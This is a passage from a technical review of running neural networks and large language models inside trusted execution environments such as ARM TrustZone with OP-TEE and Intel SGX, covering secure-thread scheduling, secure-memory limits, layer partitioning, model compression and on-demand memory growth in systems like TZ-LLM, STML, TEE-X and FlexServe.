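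Wang and colleagues ran the model on the four fast cores of a Rockchip RK3588 board, together with its NPU. They do not report how much the extra CPU threads alone contributed, since their tests compare complete systems that also differ in memory handling and NPU use. CPU threads probably still matter on a device with an NPU, because TZ-LLM runs attention and normalisation on the CPU, and the NPU made token generation only 1.3 times as fast.

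Porting the idea to OP-TEE would take more than copying the shadow threads. TZ-LLM runs on OpenHarmony's trusted OS, whose 17,000 lines already included thread management. Wang and colleagues added 112 lines to it, all for memory and device protection, so that count doesn't indicate how much work OP-TEE would need. An OP-TEE developer would have to add thread creation and locks, and let several trusted threads run in one instance. The application would also need changes, because code that relies on GlobalPlatform's one-call rule, including its memory allocator, might not be safe with several threads.

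### Why locks and contexts stay in the trusted OS

A worker's registers contain weights and intermediate results while it multiplies. If Linux stored them between monitor calls, an attacker could read part of the model or change the address at which the worker resumes, so the trusted OS must store them itself. It must also prevent one context from resuming on two cores at once, since both cores would write to the same stack.

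Locks need the same protection. Suppose a secure buffer first holds an answer that the application copies out to the client, and later holds decrypted weights. A lock makes the decrypting thread wait until the copy is finished. If Linux controlled the lock, it could let the decrypting thread proceed early, and the other thread would copy weights into normal memory. Wang and colleagues treat this as an Iago attack on thread scheduling. They defend against it by keeping the synchronisation primitives (locks and similar tools for ordering threads) inside the trusted OS. Linux can then run the shadow threads in any order, but a worker cannot proceed without the lock.

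The locks inside OP-TEE's kernel show how a trusted OS can let Linux put a thread to sleep without trusting Linux. If a lock is free, the thread takes it without leaving the secure world. If another thread holds it, the waiting thread asks Linux to let it sleep, and the holder later asks Linux to wake it. The woken thread then tries to take the lock again, so a false wake-up doesn't help an attacker. When two threads want the same lock at once, this adds four world switches, because each thread has to leave the secure world and return. A matrix library whose threads wait for each other after every small operation could lose much of its speedup this way.

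Application code can't use these locks, so inference threads would need their own. A waiting thread can avoid the world switches by spinning, which means repeatedly checking a value in shared secure memory, but this wastes a core if Linux has paused the thread it is waiting for.

### What a hostile scheduler can still do

An attacker who controls Linux can permanently stop one shadow thread, and the other workers then wait forever at the end of the layer. This is a denial of service, which the threat model excludes.

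Concurrency bugs are more worrying, because a hostile kernel that controls interrupts can pause one worker at a chosen moment and let the others run for as long as it likes. A missing lock that causes trouble once in a million runs on a phone with an uncompromised kernel could become easy to trigger. Correct locks prevent this, but each forgotten lock could cause a leak. Single-threaded code has no races between its own threads, which is a good reason to keep a small model on one core if it is fast enough.

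The kernel can also record when each worker enters and leaves the secure world and, if a lock puts threads to sleep through Linux, when they wait. This pattern could help an attacker guess the sizes of layers. Wang and colleagues say similarly that the sizes of the weight arrays and the running times of NPU jobs in their design may reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

### The SmartZone runtime

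SmartZone (2025), by Jian, Liu and colleagues, is another attempt to run inference on several threads in TrustZone. It is a different work from the Smart-Zone memory scheme that comes with Tinylib, although three researchers worked on both and the memory scheme's repository is also called SmartZone. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes the newer system as a runtime that combines trusted operators for inference, "proactive multi-threading parallel support", and secure memory allocated on demand.

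The operators presumably do the same job as the layer functions in S-Tinylib. "Proactive" could mean that the runtime prepares its threads before a layer needs them, but the review does not explain the term or how the secure threads get onto cores. It also gives no speeds.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues list language models among the models that SmartZone protects. This is weak evidence that anyone has run a large one with it, because they say the same of DarkneTZ, a 2020 system built on an image-network library. SmartZone suggests that others think the one-thread limit is worth fixing, but TZ-LLM is the better-documented design to copy.

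### Threads in an SGX enclave

Intel SGX allows several threads inside one enclave at once. Each permitted thread has a thread control structure, a small record in the enclave's protected memory that specifies where the thread may enter. The developer normally sets the number of these records in advance with the `TCSNum` setting in Intel's development kit, which limits how many threads can be inside the enclave at the same time. Later SGX hardware can add records while the enclave runs.

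The operating system still creates and schedules the enclave's threads, as Linux does for TZ-LLM's shadow threads. A thread enters the enclave through a free control structure, and the processor blocks entry through one already in use. On an interrupt, the processor saves the registers inside the enclave and clears them before the operating system takes over, whereas in TrustZone, software does this.

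Intel's kit also includes versions of pthreads and OpenMP for enclave code, so a programmer can often keep a library's parallel loops. Because the threads share the enclave's memory, they need only one copy of the weights. SGX code still has to remain secure under a hostile scheduler, and an enclave thread has to leave the enclave to sleep on a lock, much as a waiting thread in OP-TEE has to return to Linux.

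## How can a whole model run in a few megabytes of secure memory?

Extra threads help only once the model is in secure memory, and most models are too large to fit there on a stock build of OP-TEE. Engineers who want to run the whole model in secure memory can load the weights one piece at a time (sequential partitioning) or shrink the model until it fits.

### Where the limit comes from

The limit of roughly 7 MB per application that VanNostrand and colleagues reported in 2019 is a software setting. OP-TEE fixes the size of the secure world's memory at build time, and the processor would support much more. *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone*, also from 2019, reports tests in which one application could allocate at most 3 MB of the 30 MB available to applications.

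The size of secure main memory is a constant in each board's configuration file. The example value in OP-TEE's *porting guidelines* is 32 MB. In *What are the maximal heap size and stack size for Trusted Applications*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, DaneLLL (2022) gives the line to edit for the Jetson AGX Xavier board, where the size is set to 16 MB. Later work on TrustZone typically starts with a size between these two.

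Developers can give an application far more than a few megabytes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, gave one application a 250 MB heap on a Raspberry Pi 3. They had to change the size of secure memory, the address range of OP-TEE's kernel, the number of page tables and two settings in the application. This would be harder on a product such as a phone, where the firmware must also protect the extra memory. Nothing on a Raspberry Pi 3 does this. On a phone, Linux also loses that memory from boot onwards, whether or not a model is running.

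On some chips the limit is physical. The main memory of the STM32MP15 chips is unencrypted, so somebody who probes the memory chips could read it. According to STMicroelectronics' *STM32MP15 OP-TEE overview*, the full version of OP-TEE therefore runs in 256 KB of secure memory on the chip itself. A developer can reach 640 KB, the most the chip has, by adding memory intended for a coprocessor.

### Why swapping pages is expensive

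When Linux runs short of memory, it can move some pages (4 KB blocks) to flash and bring them back when a program needs them. A trusted OS can do something similar, but moving a page involves cryptography because the OS cannot leave readable secrets where an attacker might find them.

OP-TEE has a pager for chips like the STM32MP15. It keeps the pages in use on the chip and the rest in main memory. When code touches a missing page, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

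1. The processor raises a fault, and the pager chooses a page to evict.
2. If that page holds changed data, the pager encrypts it and writes it to main memory. Linaro's *fobj.c*, the OP-TEE source file that handles this, uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key and keeps a counter and a 16-byte tag for each such page.
3. The pager copies in the missing page, decrypts it and checks the tag. For read-only pages it checks a SHA-256 hash and skips the decryption, because OP-TEE's own program code is not secret.
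4. The pager maps the page, and the interrupted code continues.

Inference is close to a worst case for this scheme, because a network reads its weights in the same order on every run. Suppose the weights take 14 MB, secure memory holds 7 MB, and the pager always evicts the page that has gone unused for longest. When the second run begins, the first layers' weights are gone, and reloading them evicts the weights the run needs next. All of the about 3,400 pages miss on every run, and each miss causes a separate page fault.

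Inference code uses the weights in an order that is known in advance, so it can load a large piece of the model at once. It can then overwrite that piece without saving it, because inference never changes the weights. This is why developers split the model by hand.

### Three ways to cut a network

VanNostrand and colleagues proposed three schemes in 2019.

The simplest method is to split the model between layers. The trusted application loads and decrypts one layer, computes its outputs, and then overwrites its weights with those of the next layer, keeping only the outputs. The secure memory must therefore be large enough for the largest layer. For a fully connected layer, in which each of *n* neurons reads *n* inputs, the paper counts *n* inputs, *n*² weights and *n* biases (a bias is a constant that each neuron adds to its sum). It omits the *n* outputs, which take up little memory.

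AlexNet and VGG, two older image networks, each contain a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. With 4-byte numbers, the layer's weights take 4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or 64 MiB, while its inputs take only 16 KiB.

A layer this large must also be split internally. The application computes *s* neurons at a time and needs *n* inputs, *s* × *n* weights and *s* biases in memory. In groups of 64 neurons, the 64 MiB layer needs 64 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or 1 MiB, for weights at a time, and the application works through 64 groups. The paper requires *s* to be greater than 1 and no greater than the number of groups, but this looks like a mistake, because it later discusses computing one neuron at a time.

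VanNostrand and colleagues expect this scheme to run slower because the code can no longer compute a whole layer as one matrix multiplication. The arithmetic should slow only slightly, however, because computing a group of 64 neurons is still a matrix multiplication, and one large enough to use vector instructions efficiently. Most of the extra time comes from switching between the normal and secure worlds more often.

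The third scheme from VanNostrand and colleagues changes the network itself by splitting its later layers into independent branches, so that each neuron reads only the neurons of its own branch. The paper gives no formula for this, but between two layers of *n* neurons, *b* equal branches would need (*n*/*b*)² weights in memory at a time and *n*²/*b* in total. The new network then has to be trained and its accuracy checked. They cite earlier research in which branched networks performed well, but did not train one themselves. They would also run the early, unbranched layers in the normal world, which makes their version a form of split execution.

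The table applies the schemes to the 4,096-neuron layer. The switching times assume one round trip to the secure world per piece, at the 75.1 microseconds per switch that VanNostrand and colleagues measured.

| How the layer is cut | Weights in secure memory at once | Weights to decrypt per run | Trips | Time spent switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 64 MiB | 64 MiB | 1 | 0.15 ms |
| Groups of 64 neurons | 1 MiB | 64 MiB | 64 | 9.6 ms |
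| One neuron at a time | 16 KiB | 64 MiB | 4,096 | 615 ms |
| Four branches | 4 MiB | 16 MiB | 4 | 0.6 ms |

Smaller groups save memory but don't reduce decryption. The application overwrites each group to make room for the next, so it has to decrypt all 64 MiB again for every picture. Only the branched network reduces decryption, because it has fewer weights.

### How much memory does MobileNet-v2 need?

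Most of the 630 MB that VanNostrand and colleagues cite for MobileNet-v2 is unrelated to the model, so comparing it with their 7 MB limit is misleading.

The 630 MB figure comes from *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Bianco, Cadene and colleagues, 2018), which measured total memory use on a Titan Xp graphics card running PyTorch. MobileNet-v2's weights take up 14 MB, but even the smallest of the more than 40 networks tested used about 0.6 GB. In the paper's plot of total memory against model size, the MobileNet family falls on a line that starts at 639 MB for a model with no weights. Nearly all of the 630 MB is therefore fixed overhead from the graphics software, which a trusted application avoids by computing on the CPU.

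A better estimate adds up the inputs, outputs and weights that each layer must hold at once, and takes the largest total. In MobileNet-v2 the peak comes early, where the image is still large. One layer there reads 112 × 112 × 96 numbers (4.8 MB) and writes 56 × 56 × 96 numbers (1.2 MB), and its weights are tiny. The total is about 6 MB, so MobileNet-v2 split by layer could just about run within 7 MB, if the code and its buffers fit in the remaining megabyte.

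That peak consists almost entirely of inputs and outputs, so splitting the layer's weights into groups wouldn't lower it. If the inputs did not fit, the application would have to encrypt some of them, move them to shared memory and bring them back. VanNostrand and colleagues point out that each group of neurons needs all of the inputs, so the application would decrypt the same values again for every group. Convolutions can avoid this because each output depends only on a small patch of the input, so the code can process the picture in horizontal strips and keep only a few rows in memory.

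### What does decryption cost?

VanNostrand and colleagues estimated the overhead of cutting by layer for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. On a Raspberry Pi 3, in the normal world, LeNet took 8.23 ms per picture. It has 11 layers, and the application enters and leaves the secure world once for each, which makes 22 switches. The weights and the configuration file come to 191,790 bytes. The estimated overhead is

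22 × 75.1 µs + 191,790 × 163.7 ns = 1.65 ms + 31.40 ms = 33.05 ms

A protected run would then take about 41 ms, five times as long as an unprotected one. Decryption makes up 95% of the addition.

The 163.7 ns figure is the weak point of this estimate, because the paper gives it as the time to decrypt one "block" but multiplies it by the number of bytes. AES, the usual cipher, works on 16-byte blocks. If the figure refers to those, decryption takes 1.96 ms and the whole overhead is about 3.6 ms, a slowdown of 44% instead of 400%. The paper does not make clear which reading is right, but the lower estimate seems more likely. The board's processor runs at 600 MHz to 1.2 GHz, so 163.7 ns is 100 to 200 clock cycles, which is reasonable for decrypting a 16-byte block in software and very slow for a single byte. Decrypting the 64 MiB layer would take 0.7 seconds if the figure is per 16-byte block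 and 11 seconds if it is per byte.

The time taken to switch between worlds is better established. *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone* reports 110 microseconds to enter the secure world and 47 to leave it on the same model of board. The round trip of 157 microseconds is close to the 150 reported by VanNostrand and colleagues and the 140 reported by Xie and colleagues. These figures include time spent in OP-TEE's software as well as the processor's change of state.

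The calculation is an estimate from separate measurements, and LeNet is an odd choice for it. About 36 copies of the network would fit into 7 MB, so a sensible application would decrypt it once and keep it in memory. Decryption should also be much faster on phones than on the Raspberry Pi 3, because most phone processors have AES instructions and the Pi's does not.

### Swapping layers in practice

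Liu and colleagues built a working version of the first scheme. They wrote their own small network for OP-TEE because DarkneTZ could not move layers in and out of storage while it ran. Its three layers have 50,176, 2,048 and 320 weights, and each layer stays in OP-TEE's encrypted storage between uses.

Liu and colleagues measured training, not inference. Ten passes over 3,000 pictures of digits, in batches of 100, took 352 seconds in Linux and 400 seconds in the secure world with every layer loaded. Loading one layer at a time in the secure world took 5,972 seconds, 15 times as long as loading every layer. The worst case was 31 times as long, with two layers loaded at a time and batches of 50, but they traced part of that to a flaw in their code that swapped layers unnecessarily.

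Inference should have much less overhead than training because it only reads the weights. Training changes them, so the application has to write each layer back to storage, and writes were far slower than reads. Liu and colleagues suspect the writes were slow because they had the storage interface delete and recreate the stored object each time. Even for inference, the result is another reason to keep weights out of this interface.

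The memory results were also disappointing. Average use fell from 2.69 MB to 1.67 MB, but the peak, which determines whether a run fits, rose from 3.25 MB to 4.51 MB. While the application moved a layer, it held two copies, one as a string of bytes for the storage interface and one as matrices. The first layer also holds 95% of the weights, so loading the other two separately could not have saved much. Liu and colleagues suggest moving each layer in sections, which would shrink the buffer but require more calls. Decrypting a layer in place, in the buffer where the matrix code reads it, would avoid the second copy.

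### STML on a microcontroller

Microcontrollers, the small chips inside sensors and appliances, have much less memory than phones. In *IP Protection in TinyML*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind TZ-LLM, built STML for a board with 256 KiB of working memory, 512 KiB of flash and an SD card. Their seven test networks, which do jobs such as recognising a spoken keyword, take 145 to 420 KB of flash and 11 to 120 KB of working memory.

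STML runs a network layer by layer in the secure world. Before the device ships, an optimiser on a PC chooses which layers to keep in the chip's flash, filling as much of the free space as it can. The other layers go onto the SD card encrypted, and the secure world decrypts each one before using it.

Software on this kind of chip can mark memory as secure or non-secure while the device runs, so STML moves the boundary whenever the processor changes worlds. If the network occupies *N* KiB and the new boundary leaves room for *C* KiB, STML encrypts max(*N* − *C*, 0) KiB and writes it to the SD card. For example, if the other tasks briefly need 180 of the 256 KiB, the secure world can keep 76 KiB, so a network that occupies 120 KiB has to swap out 44 KiB and bring it back afterwards.

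The optimiser chooses these boundaries in advance to minimise the total delay

D = W + F + E + P

where *W* is the time for world switches and swapping, *F* the time for the network's arithmetic, *E* the time to encrypt and decrypt swapped data, and *P* a remainder that the boundaries do not affect, such as loading layers from the SD card. It uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate plans and keeps the fastest. This works only if the designers know which tasks will interrupt the network and how much memory each needs.

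When a network fitted into secure memory, protection added an average of 0.0026% to the running time. When it did not fit, and memory was simply split equally between the two worlds, protection added 15%. The full set of optimisations then cut the overhead by 40%, but this overstates the benefit of the memory scheme, because STML also changes the network. It replaces ordinary convolutions with ones that need less computation, reduces the number of channels and the resolution, retrains the result, and keeps the fastest version that meets a minimum accuracy. These changes alone made inference about 30% faster.

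The most effective single measure was to load the next layer from the SD card while the processor computed the current one. Without it, inference took 1.5 times as long. It helps only when secure memory has room for both layers at once.

The paper describes encrypting the data on the SD card, which the normal world can also write to, but it mentions no authentication tag. The design, and any copy of it, may therefore be vulnerable to the bit-flipping attack that Vandenberghe and colleagues describe.

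### TEE-X shrinks the weights

*TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, August 2026) avoids swapping by making the model small enough to stay in secure memory. It applies this to vision transformers, which are image networks made up mostly of large weight matrices. Its main example, DeiT-Small, takes 82.66 MB.

TEE-X approximates each large weight matrix as the product of two thinner ones. A matrix *W* that turns *n* inputs into *m* outputs has *n* × *m* weights. Its replacement is *A* × *B*, where *A* is *n* × *h* and *B* is *h* × *m*, so the pair has only *h* × (*n* + *m*) weights. For example, one of DeiT-Small's matrices has 384 inputs and 1,536 outputs, which makes 589,824 weights. With *h* = 154, the pair has about 296,000. The number of multiplications falls in the same proportion.

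A small *h* loses information, so TEE-X gives a larger *h* to the layers that need it:

1. It adds random noise to one layer's weights, in proportion to their size, and measures how far the model's accuracy drops.
2. It sorts the layers by this sensitivity into three groups.
3. It divides a total budget for *h* among the groups according to their sensitivity.
4. It trains the thin matrices to reproduce the original model's answers and the outputs of its individual layers.

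Layers in the same group share one matrix *B*, and TEE-X stores most of the weights in 4 bits instead of 32. The 4-bit format alone would bring DeiT-Small down to about 10 MB. Factoring and sharing reduce it further, to between 1.75 and 3.48 MB. At the smallest size, the model scored 94.64% when the budget was divided by sensitivity, against 91.27% when every layer got the same *h*.

The next table gives results for DeiT-Small on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The three compressed versions ran in OP-TEE on one core of a Jetson AGX Xavier.

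| Version | Size | Accuracy | Time per picture | Peak secure memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on the GPU | 82.66 MB | 97.29% | 1.02 s | none |
| Compressed | 3.48 MB | 96.48% | 1.08 s | 21.9 MB |
| Compressed further | 2.93 MB | 96.40% | 1.01 s | 18.1 MB |
| Compressed most | 1.75 MB | 94.64% | 0.96 s | 10.1 MB |

Accuracy drops more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a 4.63 MB version scored 76.44%, against 79.72% for the original. It still did better than the alternatives that Wilson and colleagues compared. Storing each weight in 2 bits gave 71.90% at 6.18 MB, and pruning, which removes parts of the network, gave 60.51% at 33 MB.

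Peak memory rises and falls with the size of the stored model and is about six times as large. This suggests that the application expands the 4-bit weights into 32-bit numbers before multiplying them, although Wilson and colleagues do not explain the ratio. A developer who plans for the file size will badly underestimate the secure memory needed. With the 16 MB setting from the NVIDIA forum, only the smallest version would fit on this board, and none would fit in 7 MB.

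Compression and vector instructions sped up the model by about the same amount. A naive version of the full model took 4.43 seconds in the secure world. Vector instructions alone brought this to 1.80 seconds, compression alone to 1.77, and both together to 1.08. Elsewhere the paper gives 3.13 seconds for the full model with vector instructions, without explaining the difference from 1.80.

The paper's main claim, that TEE-X matches the speed of a GPU, deserves scepticism because the GPU baseline was probably poorly optimised. One second per picture is very slow for that board's GPU. Bianco and colleagues measured 53 ms for ResNet-50, which needs a similar amount of arithmetic, on an older Jetson with a smaller GPU. The speedup over naive code in the secure world is the more useful result.

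TEE-X also leaves the protection of the weights to whoever deploys it. A Linux program loads the compressed weights into normal memory and passes them to the trusted application, and the paper describes no encryption. Encrypting the weights should add little overhead, because the application can decrypt the compressed model once at load time and keep it in secure memory.

### Why language models need something else

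The slowdown from sequential partitioning depends on how many times the processor uses each weight after decrypting it. A convolution applies the same weights across the whole picture. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights and performs roughly two billion multiplications per picture, so it uses each weight more than 150 times on average, and this arithmetic takes long enough that decryption adds relatively little to the running time. A fully connected layer uses each weight only once per picture, so decryption slows it down proportionally more.

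A language model has the same problem as the fully connected layer, because it uses most of its weights once for every token it writes. If it were split by layer, Llama 3.1 8B would have to load and decrypt all 7.5 GB of its weights each time. Even at 1 GB per second, which would be fast for reading from flash and decrypting together, each token would take 7.5 seconds and a 100-token answer more than 12 minutes. Compression on the scale of TEE-X would not be enough either. A 47-fold reduction, the most that Wilson and colleagues tried on DeiT-Small, would still leave the 8-bit model at about 160 MB, and nobody has shown that a language model would remain useful at that size. To run a language model at a practical speed, the secure world has to hold gigabytes of decrypted weights until the answer is finished.

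## Can secure memory grow when a large model needs it?

Secure memory can grow while a device is running, but TrustZone makes this slow. Two research systems, TZ-LLM and FlexServe, take memory from Linux when a prompt arrives and return it afterwards. TZ-LLM protects this memory by enlarging a TrustZone region, whereas FlexServe uses a small hypervisor that can protect any page.

### Why a phone cannot set 8 GB aside

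A phone maker could reserve enough secure memory at boot to keep a language model there permanently. Wang and colleagues, who built TZ-LLM, found that 8-bit Llama-3-8B needs 8.4 GB, including its working buffers. Those buffers hold activations (the outputs each layer passes to the next) and the KV cache (a store of intermediate results that grows with every token).

FlexServe (Wu et al.) reports that a 16 GB OnePlus 12 phone used 8.83 GB straight after booting, with no app open. Reserving 8.4 GB would leave 7.6 GB, less than the phone was already using. Linux could probably free some memory by dropping cached data, but little would be left for apps.

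The alternative is to take the memory from Linux only while the model runs. This is awkward because each of the TZASC's few regions must be physically contiguous.

### Why contiguous memory is slow to get

After a phone has run for a while, its free 4 KB pages are scattered among used ones, a condition called fragmentation. This rarely affects ordinary programs, because page tables can make scattered pages look like one block. The TZASC checks each physical address against the start and end of its regions without using page tables, so it cannot combine scattered free pages into one region.

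The usual workaround is Linux's contiguous memory allocator (CMA). A talk published by the Linux Foundation (2012) explains the idea: Linux reserves a block at boot, then lends it out until a device needs it. Only movable pages can go there, meaning pages whose contents Linux can copy elsewhere without disturbing the program that owns them. When a driver asks for the block, Linux empties it page by page:

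1. It allocates a new page outside the block.
2. It unmaps the old page, so that no program can change it during the copy.
3. It copies the data across.
4. It points the program's page table at the new page.
5. It releases the old page to the driver.

The kernel commit that added the page type for this, *mm: mmzone: MIGRATE_CMA migration type added*, gives 10 MiB as an example of a big request. A language model needs about 800 times as much, so Linux may have to copy gigabytes. With memory nearly full, Wang and colleagues measured 1.9 GB per second, or 3.8 GB per second with four threads. On a 16 GB board with 8 GB in use, Wu and colleagues took 6.44 seconds to allocate 8 GB from CMA, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation, which can use pages from anywhere.

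CMA can also fail outright. Yescas and Singh (2025), in *CMA allocations fail due to pinned MOVABLE pages*, describe an Android camera app that requests 254 MiB and doesn't get it. The cause is direct I/O, in which a storage device writes straight into a program's pages, and Linux cannot move those pages during the transfer. Each transfer is short, but after a system update so many start that Linux keeps finding pages it can't move. Android now retries the allocation five times, but Yescas and Singh, who work at Google, still see failures on customers' phones.

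Wang and colleagues put the CMA regions on Android phones at 2 GB or more, or 20% of memory. An 8 GB model would need a much larger region, with many more pages to clear. They created memory pressure with stress-ng, a tool that fills memory and keeps using it. Linux can presumably move the pages stress-ng fills, so the tests are weak evidence of how often a real phone would fail to find the memory.

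*The guaranteed contiguous memory allocator* (Corbet, 2025) describes a proposed fix. Until the reserved block is needed, Linux would use it only for copies of file data that it can discard at any time. Allocation would be quick and would always succeed if the requests fit in the block. However, apps could no longer keep their own data there. That is acceptable for a camera buffer, but for 8 GB on a 16 GB phone it would be nearly as bad as a permanent reservation.

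OP-TEE's developers have started to borrow memory in a similar way. Wiklander (2025) asked the kernel's maintainers to add dynamically allocated protected memory to Linux 6.18, and one of Wiklander's patches takes that memory from CMA. The intended uses are secure video playback, secure video recording and trusted user interfaces, so someone porting a language model would still have to build the loading and caching described below.

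### Where TZ-LLM's 11.6 seconds go

Wang and colleagues first built a naive baseline, which they call the strawman. It runs llama.cpp, a popular inference framework, in the secure world and starts cold, with none of the model in secure memory. They timed it with Llama-3-8B and a 512-token prompt on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a 16 GB board with the RK3588 chip and a fast solid-state drive.

| Step before the model can read the prompt | Time |
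|---|---|
| Start llama.cpp, read the model's metadata, build the tokenizer | 2.31 s |
| Allocate the KV cache and activations | 0.17 s |
| Allocate contiguous memory for the weights | 4.18 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from flash | 4.05 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.89 s |
| Total | 11.60 s |

The tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model works on, accounts for 1.8 seconds of the first row. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues attribute all 11.6 seconds to allocation, reading and decryption, but their breakdown shows that about a fifth is start-up work. The time spent reading the file isn't due to protection either, because an unprotected app that did not keep the model in memory would also have to read it.

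These delays lengthen the time to first token (TTFT), the wait between sending a prompt and getting the first token of the answer. They are a small part of TTFT in the naive version, because the CPU then spends another 164.6 seconds on prefill, when the model processes the prompt. The NPU ran prefill 12.5 times as fast, which would cut it to about 13 seconds. An 11.6-second cold start would then nearly double the wait.

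### Loading weights during the computation

A language model, like an image network, uses its weights in a known order. The framework represents the computation as a graph, where each node is an operation such as a matrix multiplication and each arrow shows which result an operation needs. The operations for layer 1 use only layer 1's weights, so the trusted application knows which weights to fetch next.

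TZ-LLM therefore starts computing long before the whole model is loaded. Before each operation in the graph, it adds jobs that allocate memory for the operation's weights, read them from flash, and decrypt them. While the NPU multiplies matrices for one layer, the storage device reads a later layer and the CPU cores decrypt the one in between. Wang and colleagues call this pipelined restoration.

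The pipeline can't be faster than its busiest part. If *F* is the total time for reading from flash, *P* the total work for the CPU, and *A* the total time for the model's arithmetic on the CPU and NPU, then

TTFT ≥ max(*F*, *P*, *A*)

*P* includes allocation and decryption as well as the CPU's share of the arithmetic. For Llama-3-8B, *F* is about 4 seconds for any prompt. With 512 tokens, *A* is about 13 seconds, so nearly all the loading can happen in the background. If arithmetic time is proportional to prompt length, a 32-token prompt needs less than a second of arithmetic, and the user waits mostly for flash reads.

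The CPU cores are the hardest part to schedule, because allocation, decryption and some of the model's arithmetic all compete for them. In TZ-LLM, a core runs the next piece of the model's arithmetic if it is ready. Otherwise it does the allocation or decryption that the earliest waiting operation needs.

Under this rule alone, a core can start a long allocation for a much later layer just before another operation becomes ready, leaving the NPU idle. TZ-LLM avoids this by splitting allocation and decryption into small pieces and checking for more urgent work between them. The pipeline reduced TTFT by up to 31.7% without these interruptions, and adding them reduced it by up to another 16.2%.

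With a fifth of the weights already in memory, the time to first token came within 10.4% of the theoretical minimum in every test. A better schedule would therefore gain little on this board. To go much faster, a developer would have to reduce the work or use faster hardware.

### Growing and shrinking the region

TZ-LLM uses two TZASC regions. One holds the weights. The other holds fixed-size buffers followed by the KV cache, which comes last because it grows as the answer gets longer. Growing the weights region takes two calls to the trusted OS, with the file read between them:

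1. The trusted application calls `extend_allocated`. The trusted OS asks a Linux driver for memory from CMA, directly after the memory it already has.
2. The trusted OS checks that the address it gets back really is adjacent. A hostile kernel could return any address, which would be an Iago attack.
3. Linux reads the encrypted weights straight into the new memory, which is still unprotected.
4. The trusted application calls `extend_protected`. The trusted OS moves the end of the TZASC region past the new memory and maps it into the application.
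5. The trusted application checks the data and decrypts it.

The two-step design is safe because the data is still encrypted while Linux can reach it, provided the application checks the data only after step 4. A simpler design would protect the memory first, but then Linux couldn't write to it, and the weights would have to pass through a separate shared buffer, which adds a copy.

To give memory back, the application calls `shrink`. The trusted OS wipes the memory at the end of the region, moves the boundary back and returns the memory to CMA. The region can grow and shrink only at this end, which suits a language model because its weights are loaded in order and can be freed in reverse. If the application could free any part of the region, gaps would appear and the trusted OS would need code to close them.

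### Keeping the first layers

After an answer, TZ-LLM keeps the decrypted weights in secure memory until Linux runs short of memory. It then releases the last layers first, because the next prompt needs the earliest layers immediately, while the application can reload later layers during the computation.

Wang and colleagues varied the cached share of the model from zero to 100%. Time to first token fell roughly linearly as the cache grew, then levelled off once the rest of the model could load during computation without delaying it. Longer prompts reach this point with a smaller cache because they take longer to compute, which leaves more time for loading.

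TZ-LLM also saves the initialised state of llama.cpp, including its tokenizer, as an encrypted checkpoint in flash. It restores the checkpoint for each new request, which avoids most of the 2.3 seconds of start-up.

### How long the user waits with TZ-LLM

Wang and colleagues tested four models, from TinyLlama (1 GB of weights) to Llama-3-8B. They filled the board's memory in every test to force the contiguous memory allocator (CMA) to move pages. TZ-LLM's time to first token was 77.1% to 91.1% shorter than the naive version's.

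Most of that gain is unrelated to memory. The NPU alone cut TTFT by up to 87.2%. The saved start-up state then cut the remaining time by up to 36.8%, and the pipeline cut it by up to 40.6%. A fairer way to judge the memory design is to compare it with an unprotected version that also uses the NPU and loads its weights through a pipeline.

| Prompt length | Extra TTFT over the unprotected cold start |
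|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 2.5% to 22.3% |
| 128 tokens | 22.2% to 55.3% |
| 512 tokens | 10.2% to 15.2% |

The middle row, at 128 tokens, is the worst because the CPU is the bottleneck there, so every second of allocation delays the answer. With a short prompt, allocation and decryption happen while the system waits for the flash, and with a long one they happen while the NPU computes. On three sets of realistic prompts, the average slowdown was between 5.2% and 28.3%, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

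Without its cache, TZ-LLM was up to 8.5 times slower to respond than an unprotected app that always keeps the whole model in memory. On UltraChat, a set of chat conversations with short prompts, it took about 2.5 to 3.7 times as long. With longer prompts, for summarising chats and operating apps, it was only 8.1% to 21.2% slower. The cache therefore matters much more for a chat assistant than for a summariser.

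TZ-LLM works less well with mixture-of-experts models. These contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The choice depends on the input, so the application cannot predict which experts to fetch. TZ-LLM therefore spends time loading all of them, including ones the first prompt never uses. Wang and colleagues argue that later prompts may use them, but this helps only if Linux has not reclaimed the memory by then.

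TZ-LLM also keeps all the weights in memory while it generates the answer, so it can't run a model larger than the memory it can borrow. Wang and colleagues leave swapping weights during generation to future work.

### FlexServe protects memory page by page

FlexServe comes from the same institute in Shanghai, and Jinyu Gu and Zhichao Hua worked on both systems. It avoids contiguous allocation by using a feature of Arm's virtual machine support, rather than the TZASC, for the weights.

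When a hypervisor runs beneath Linux at EL2, the processor can translate each address that Linux's page tables produce a second time, through a stage-2 page table that only the hypervisor can change. If the hypervisor removes a page from this table, neither Linux nor its apps can reach that page, wherever it is in physical memory.

Wu and colleagues call their hypervisor Flex-Monitor and the memory it protects Flex-Mem. TrustZone still classifies these pages as normal memory, which secure software can also access. FlexServe's own code, stack and global variables stay in ordinary secure memory.

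To allocate Flex-Mem, the trusted OS (OP-TEE here) sends a request to a helper process in Linux, which allocates ordinary pages and pins them so that Linux won't move them. Linux loads the encrypted weights into these pages, Flex-Monitor removes the pages from the stage-2 table, and the trusted application decrypts the weights. As in TZ-LLM, the memory is protected after loading and before decryption.

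#### Memory that Linux can take back but not read

When Linux runs short of memory, it requests the number of pages it needs from the helper. The helper passes the request to the trusted application, which selects the pages to give up. Linux therefore manages how much memory the trusted application uses, as it would for any app, without access to its contents.

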